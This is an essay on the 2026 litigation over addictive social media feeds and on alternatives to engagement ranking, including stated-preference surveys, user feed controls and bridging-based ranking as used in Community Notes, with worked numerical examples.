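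The companies have a similar problem, because to show that their feeds express something, they have to show that the feeds reflect somebody's judgement about the content. YouTube's vice president of engineering told the court that its recommender is meant to predict what will be "relevant, enjoyable, and valuable" to a user. If YouTube could prove that this aim shapes the ranking even when that reduces viewing time, it would have a better argument that its feed is expressive and a good defence against Klenk.

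### What the state didn't have to prove

In a First Amendment case, the government has to justify a law only after the challenger makes a plausible claim that the law restricts expression. Because Davila found no expression, California did not have to show in this proceeding that personalized feeds harm children or that a ban would help them.

That worries some of his critics. Clay Calvert of the think tank AEI argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026) that it harms the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila had already answered the second point by noting that minors can still search for whatever they like. The technology blog Techdirt (2026) calls the justification for an earlier version of the bill "blatantly junk science".

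Another appeals court has reached a similar result, but its approach requires the state to justify the law. On 14 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit lifted an order that had blocked a Florida law barring children under 14 from having social media accounts, as The Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026) explains. The judges accepted that the law affects speech, but found that it applies to platforms based on their features, not their content. Florida therefore had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important state interest and a law that fits it reasonably well. The law probably meets that standard. Under it, evidence about what feeds do to children would matter much more than it did before Davila.

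The companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit is expected to hear the case next spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

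### Section 230 and the lawsuits

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is another obstacle for private plaintiffs and states that want compensation. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted, so a mother who sues because a stranger's video hurt her child will usually lose. Lawyers have therefore based their cases on what the company built. K.G.M.'s lawyers did so, and the New Mexico Department of Justice says its complaint against Meta deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher.

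Some plaintiffs have used *Moody* to get around Section 230. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video in her feed. The judges reasoned that if a platform's curated feed is its own expression, its recommendations are its own speech, and Section 230 covers only the speech of others. The companies reject that conclusion in such suits, though they argued before Davila that their feeds are their own expression. They say a publisher can express itself through its selection while other people write the material. If courts follow Davila, plaintiffs will lose this argument and have to base their claims on the platforms' design.

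On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal in which Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok sought to stop addiction lawsuits before trial, because it did not yet have jurisdiction. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges said Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from being sued. About 2,400 suits can therefore go on, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. The ruling was procedural and leaves open whether Section 230 protects infinite scroll or an engagement-trained ranking once a jury has found that they did harm.

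### New Mexico against Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta tested two legal theories. In the first phase, New Mexico accused Meta of breaking the state's Unfair Practices Act by telling the public that its platforms were safe while knowing that they facilitated the sexual exploitation of children. In March the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, as PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports. This theory concerns honesty, so a company that had described the same feeds accurately would have faced less legal risk under it.

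In the second phase, which ran for most of May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered without a jury whether Instagram and Facebook are a public nuisance, a legal category better known from cases about polluted rivers and noisy factories. In August he ruled that they are. He concluded that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (Hendrix, 2026). According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, he compared the platforms' effects to emissions that put the surrounding community at risk. New Mexico's teenagers may have had more troubles than others to begin with, but that didn't change the outcome, since a polluter has to clean up even in a town where people were already ill.

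The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million. Of this, $420 million is for treating young people and the rest is for awareness, prevention and other purposes, according to the Associated Press (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). The judge also ordered new child safeguards under outside supervision.

His order left out autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations, the features that lawyers in these cases have most often called addictive. One of his reasons, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*, was that other platforms use the same features, so an order against Meta alone would put it at an unreasonable disadvantage, and industry-wide change has to come from the legislature or the executive. KANW (2026) reports that he also repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as limits on what he could order, and that he thought federal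 children's privacy law prevented him from imposing stricter age checks.

So Meta has to pay for the harm but may keep the features that its critics blame for much of it. Courts often award damages in cases where they wouldn't order a company to redesign its product. But the argument about competitors would apply to any practice that a whole industry had adopted. On Klenk's account, a feature that a company keeps only because it holds people's attention is manipulative however many rivals have it. Still, if teenagers would move to another app with endless scrolling, a judge who banned it only on Instagram would protect few of them.

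### Meta's settlement and California's next law

The settlement that ended the states' federal trial against Meta in August 2026 addressed the same worry through its payment terms. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, put the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, while Meta put it at about $18 billion. Part of the sum depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt the same measures and make matching payments. Meta urged them to, but neither has joined.

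The settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day, restrictions at night and fewer notifications during school hours. They can also choose a feed without an algorithm, and their parents can make that the default. A teenager whose family leaves the settings alone will still get a ranked feed, though for less of the day.

California has gone further with Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. From 1 January 2027, the law bars platforms from providing users under 16 with addictive feeds, autoplay and any other feature the attorney general adds by regulation. It applies to every covered platform, so it avoids the problem that troubled Biedscheid.

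Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on 4 November. TikTok's lawyers argue that the law overrides a choice SB 976 leaves to families. In their example, a mother gives her fifteen-year-old daughter a daily limit of thirty minutes and is happy for the app to introduce her to new musicians and science teachers. Under AB 1709 she can't allow that. The argument is fair if the feed does what the mother thinks it does, but the law would apply whether the app chose the science videos because they were good or because they kept the girl watching. By 6 November no court had ruled on the suits.

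## What could a feed optimize instead of engagement?

Most laws on feeds restrict how platforms hold children's attention, and few specify what platforms should rank posts by instead. The European Commission goes further and wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences. Two well-known replacements for engagement are stated preference, which ranks posts by what users say they want, and bridging-based ranking, which favours posts approved of by people who usually disagree with each other.

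Suppose the company with the invented feed also predicts how likely the user is to say a post was worth her time, and what share of each of two opposed political camps would approve of it.

| Post | Engagement score | Chance she says "worth my time" | Approval in each camp | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outrage clip | 1.90 | 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, explainer | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
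| C, flood warning | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ranking the posts by engagement score gives the order A, B, C, and ranking them by predicted survey answers gives B, C, A. Ranking them by the lower of the two camps' approval rates gives C, B, A, because the clip delights one camp but hardly anyone in the other approves of it.

### Asking people what was worth their time

Platforms collect stated preferences by showing a few users a question under a post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A model trained on their answers predicts how other users would answer about other posts, and the platform can then add that prediction to the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of researchers and platform staff, at which five of the seven platforms present said they already used such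 surveys.

Surveys have a clear advantage over engagement data because the platform can choose at random whom to ask. Likes and replies come mostly from a small share of users and can be gamed.

Internal Facebook documents describe two tests. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it used a model that predicted which posts people would dismiss by clicking the X in the corner. Its measure of "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8 to 10% less common. Outsiders can't check how Facebook ran these tests, but the changes are large enough to suggest that such signals have some effect.

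The answers are sparse, however, and hard to predict. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. A well-calibrated model that weak would predict nearly the same rate for most posts, so the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 in the table overstates how well the method can distinguish between posts.

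The answers also skew positive. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a four or a five on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube at one point offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", presumably to spread out the ratings. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry, so whoever writes the question has some influence over the order of the feed.

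Even accurate predictions can miss what matters on a particular evening. The user may think the explainer and the warning are both worth her time, and like the explainer slightly more. But she can read the explainer tomorrow, when the warning will be useless.

Platforms also worry about money, and giving up engagement predictions altogether is expensive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Adding other signals seems to cost much less, and the cost may not last. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook removed some of its quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years.

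Kleinberg and his colleagues' model predicts this pattern, since users who get little value from their visits eventually stop coming back. But both examples involve quality scores, not surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this link.

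### Telling the feed what to show

A platform can let users say what they want to see instead of predicting what they would say. In December 2025 Instagram introduced an editable list of the topics its system had inferred a user was interested in, according to Leech's *How to train your algorithm* (2026). Users of Threads, another Meta app, had been jokingly writing posts that began "Dear algo" and asked for more or less of something. Since February 2026 such a post has changed the user's feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). The Indian Express' *Fed up with your feed?* describes a newer version that keeps the request private and lasts from a day to a week. In October Facebook added a tool that takes requests in the user's own words and adjusts her recommendations within the same session.

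A request like this resembles a search query. If a user types "anything about the river tonight" and the feed puts the warning first because it answers her request, the ranking is closer to revealing reasons than one based on predicted replies.

How close it comes depends on what happens after the tool reads her request. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says Facebook combines the text with "everything we already understand about what you enjoy", which it has mostly inferred from engagement. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, points out that the ranking systems still decide what people see. The request might therefore determine only which posts are considered, while predicted engagement determines their order, as in the search engine that ranks matching pages by clicks. Meta also decides which requests users can make. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm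 now*, noted that when Instagram extended its tool to the main feed in June, users couldn't ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow.

Few people are likely to use these tools. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control apart from following accounts, though one had increased use as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Workshop participants thought language models might make controls more flexible, but questioned whether people who rarely use a button would write out their preferences in sentences.

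Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* suggests, more cynically, that such tools are meant to reassure people, who feel in control whether or not they use them. This is one writer's guess, but if it were right, Meta would have chosen the control itself as a way to influence people.

People who do use the tools may not describe what they want very well. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of building custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. Participants either described the feed they wanted or answered an interview designed to bring out gaps and awkward cases in their descriptions, and they significantly preferred the feeds that came from the interviews. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) had ten people compare three versions of a feed-building tool and found that the number of controls mattered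 less than whether people could check what their instructions had produced and fix it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

None of this helps a user who doesn't know that the river is rising. She wouldn't think to ask for the warning, even though she has the strongest reason to read it, so a person or a system still has to choose some posts that she hasn't requested.

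### Approval from people who disagree

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) propose that social media algorithms favour what increases understanding and trust between opposed groups. They worry that growing divisiveness leads to political violence and makes it harder for societies to deal with shared problems. They see ranking as a way of allocating people's attention, which algorithms already do on social media. A bridging feed can still include arguments, since they aim to make room for productive conflict.

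A simple version of the idea is to score each item by the lower of two groups' approval rates. An average over all users would instead give more weight to the larger group. Suppose 80% of users are in the group that likes the outrage clip. The clip's average approval is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, against 0.68 for the warning and 0.58 for the explainer, so the clip comes first again. Its lower approval rate stays at 0.1 however large that group is.

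The biggest working example is Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Until early March 2022, a kind of majority rule decided which notes appeared (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Since then, a note has appeared only if people with different points of view rated it helpful.

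The system doesn't ask raters about their politics. It works out who tends to agree with whom from the ratings alone, using a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out. The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

r̂(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
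- i(u) is how lenient this rater is.
- f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i(n), the note's intercept, is the helpfulness left over when the model has allowed for everything else.

Only the intercept counts towards the note's verdict. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40.

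The model removes the part of a note's approval that viewpoint explains, because otherwise raters on one side could get a note shown just by outnumbering the other side. In an invented example, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, with i(u) at zero, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Nine raters at +1 call a note helpful and one at −1 doesn't. If f(n) is 0.5, the model predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the nine and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the tenth, which matches their ratings. Viewpoint explains every rating, so the note's intercept is zero and the note stays hidden. Its 90% helpful ratings would have met Birdwatch's earlier threshold of 84%.

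Suppose another note gets ten helpful ratings, five from each side. Raising f(n) would improve the prediction for one side and worsen it for the other, so the model fits the ratings by raising the intercept. The intercept reaches 0.5, and the note appears.

If only people at +1 have rated a note, and all ten like it, the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. Any intercept and viewpoint that add up to 0.5 would fit. The training settles the matter by penalizing large values, and it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints:

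penalty = 0.15 × i(n)² + 0.03 × f(n)²

The penalty is smallest when the viewpoint is five times the intercept, which gives an intercept of about 0.08 and a viewpoint of about 0.42. More support from the same side wouldn't change these values. An ordinary recommender can use the same equation for the opposite purpose, to find items whose viewpoint matches the user's own.

Anyone can reproduce the system's decisions from public code and data, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out. Outsiders can't do that for most feeds.

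Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed its users to see whether the notes helped. In the survey used to pick the algorithm, people who saw notes chosen by this model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the earlier rule. Choosing the best performer from several candidates tends to exaggerate its lead, and in a later survey the reduction was about 26%. The gain in perceived helpfulness over the baselines was about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats. In live tests on Twitter, people who saw the notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

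### Bridging in a whole feed

A note is a short correction, and raters judge whether it helps people understand something. Most posts in a feed aren't written for that purpose, so a rule that works for notes may not work for posts.

One of the five rankings Stray and colleagues tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was close to the rule in the table. For 1,433 people, it replaced posts about politics and social issues with posts that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Polarization fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance, and people spent less time on X. Technical delays made this ranking start late, so the trial may have missed a small effect.

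Two of the other rankings did measurably reduce polarization, each by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. One raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and lowered those with insults or moral outrage. The other inserted news from 95 credible outlets of different political leanings. Neither ranked posts by whether both sides would approve of them. The trial is therefore better evidence that changing a feed can reduce polarization than that feeds should rank by cross-group approval.

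The rankings did little commercial harm. Across all five, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, especially those whose feeds contained added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that such posts can be unpleasant and may have displaced posts people valued. Ranking for bridging can therefore conflict with ranking for users' stated preferences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

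### Is a predicted answer better than a predicted click?

Cunningham and colleagues remark that predicting a survey answer is "no different in principle" from predicting a like or a reply. They are talking about modelling, but the remark also matters for anyone who accepts Klenk's charge. If engagement ranking is manipulative because it chooses posts by their predicted effect, ranking by survey answers or cross-group approval may be manipulative too, even if the effect it aims for is better.

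The false flood rumour would do as well as the real warning in either feed, because people in both camps who live near the river would believe it.

But a platform can treat survey answers, like the figures on the editor's traffic dashboard, either as evidence of what users have reason to see or as an outcome to produce. On Klenk's account, only the first use could clear the ranking of the charge of manipulation, and that defense depends on how well the answers show what users have reason to see.

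A helpful rating is better evidence than a reply, because someone can reply to a post out of annoyance but has to make some judgement about a note to rate it as helpful. Raters seem to judge notes partly on their merits. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study by Solovev and Pröllochs in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher for notes that linked to an outside source. Notes that linked to highly biased sources, on either side, did worse.

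Agreement between political opponents is even better evidence that a post is sound. Suppose left-wing readers approve of posts that suit the left 90% of the time when the posts are sound and 80% of the time when they aren't. Right-wing readers approve of the same posts 50% of the time when they are sound and 10% when they aren't. If such a post starts with an even chance of being sound, a left-wing reader's approval raises that chance only to 53%, since 0.9/0.8 is barely more than one. If a right-wing reader independently approves as well, the odds become (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.1) = 5.6 to 1, or about 85%. This gives the engineer a reason to use cross-group approval that doesn't depend on whether it makes people calmer.

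Companies don't always use survey answers as evidence. Workshop participants said that platforms could try out different wordings to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting posts on this basis may well have been justified, but a company that picks its question this way learns little about users' reasons from the answers. And a company that keeps a survey model only while it increases retention fails Klenk's relaxed test for the same reason as one that optimizes for clicks.

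Researchers can have the same problem with better motives. Stray and colleagues wanted rankings that would make people less hostile to the other party, and say openly that this raises ethical and political questions. If they lift a compassionate post because it will warm readers towards their opponents, they have chosen it for its effect on attitudes. Readers may have good reason to feel warmer, but on Klenk's view that no more clears the researchers than it clears the school board that rearranges its cafeteria. The charge would be weaker if the post showed readers something true about their opponents and the researchers had chosen it for that. (The participants had also agreed to take part in the study.)

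Another approach is to score what a post says. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) did this with classifiers, and readers found the re-ranked comments more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. The scores depend on a post's words rather than on predicted reactions to it. But a constructive tone isn't the same as a good reason. The neighbour's warning might read "GET OUT NOW", and some angry posts are about real injustices.

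A language model could go further by comparing the warning with the river gauge and checking whether the user's street lies in the flood zone. It would then demote the rumour regardless of what anyone thought of it. Of the available designs, this is the most sensitive to users' reasons, but somebody has to tell the model what counts as a reason for this user, and the model needs information about her that she may not want to share. The company would also have to ask people in order to find out whether the model chooses well, but it would use their responses to check the ranking rather than as the target to optimize.

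| What decides a post's place | Would the warning lose its place if it were false? |
|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | No, if the predicted reactions stay the same |
| Predicted survey answers | Only if users find out and say so |
| The user's own request | Not necessarily, since a rumour about the river also matches it |
| Approval from both camps | Only if enough people in either camp spot the error |
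| A check of what the post says | Yes, if the check includes the facts |

A cautious company might keep engagement and use one of the other measures as a constraint. If the invented feed admits only posts with at least a 0.5 chance of a "worth my time" answer, it leaves out the clip, and ranking by engagement puts the explainer above the warning. As with the rule about urgent posts, the company escapes the charge of indifference only for the choice the constraint explains, in this case leaving out the clip. Facebook did something comparable in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they rank political and health posts differently from other posts.

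Explanations shown to users help less than they seem to. The workshop found no strong evidence that they affect retention in general, though one platform reported that telling users which of their acquaintances had clicked on an item increased retention. An accurate explanation is also limited to what the ranking used. Under the invented formula, the label on the clip would read "because you are likely to reply to this". That might lead the user to discount the clip, but it gives her no reason to watch it. The label "because your street may flood tonight" would give her a reason to read the warning, but it would be accurate only if the ranker took account of the flood.

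### Sound views that only one side accepts

In the example of the right-wing readers, the rule that makes approval such good evidence also rejects many sound posts. These readers approve of a sound left-wing post only half the time, so a rule that needs one approval from each side would pass only 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of such posts. Critics of bridging fear that it buries minority views this way, including correct ones.

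People who live by the river approve of the candidate's accurate photographs of the crack in the flood wall at a rate of 0.9. People uphill, who would have to help pay for repairs, approve at 0.1. A bridging feed that ranks posts by the lower approval rate would rank the photographs equally with the outrage clip, whose lower rate is also 0.1. An engagement feed might do better here, since the quarrel about the wall would draw replies.

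Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of the notes. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, which hardly anyone defends, and 6.7% for notes about immigration. A feed built on the same principle would probably favour subjects on which people already agree.

They also found that a single scale of viewpoints isn't enough. The main scale looks like left against right, and a second, largely independent scale seems to reflect how much people trust institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, though that label is their interpretation. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also divided people least on the second scale, and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful,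 and they would stay unpublished under the current rule even if the model included a second scale. But the one-scale model can't record that people at one end of the second scale found them helpful.

Dissenting raters can lose influence too. In the 2022 system, a rater's votes counted only if at least 66% of her early ratings matched the provisional verdicts. This rule and a similar filter for note writers removed roughly half of the raters. The rule keeps out careless and malicious people, but also anyone who is often right when most others are wrong. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues that such systems push minority raters towards the majority's view, and that raters should be judged by their demonstrated reliability instead of their agreement with others. That would help only where somebody can check the answers independently.

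Defenders of bridging can reply that a low rank isn't censorship, and that Ovadya and Thorburn want productive conflict rather than silence. This is fair when users can easily find low-ranked posts elsewhere, but less convincing for a feed like X's, which shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates.

Bridging would answer more of the objection if it applied to fewer posts. A platform could use cross-group approval only to decide which political posts by strangers to promote, without changing how it ranks posts from accounts that people follow. It could also reserve some places in the feed for posts with strong evidence behind them, whoever approves of them. The candidate's photographs would then reach his followers and, if the company could verify the crack, the people uphill as well.
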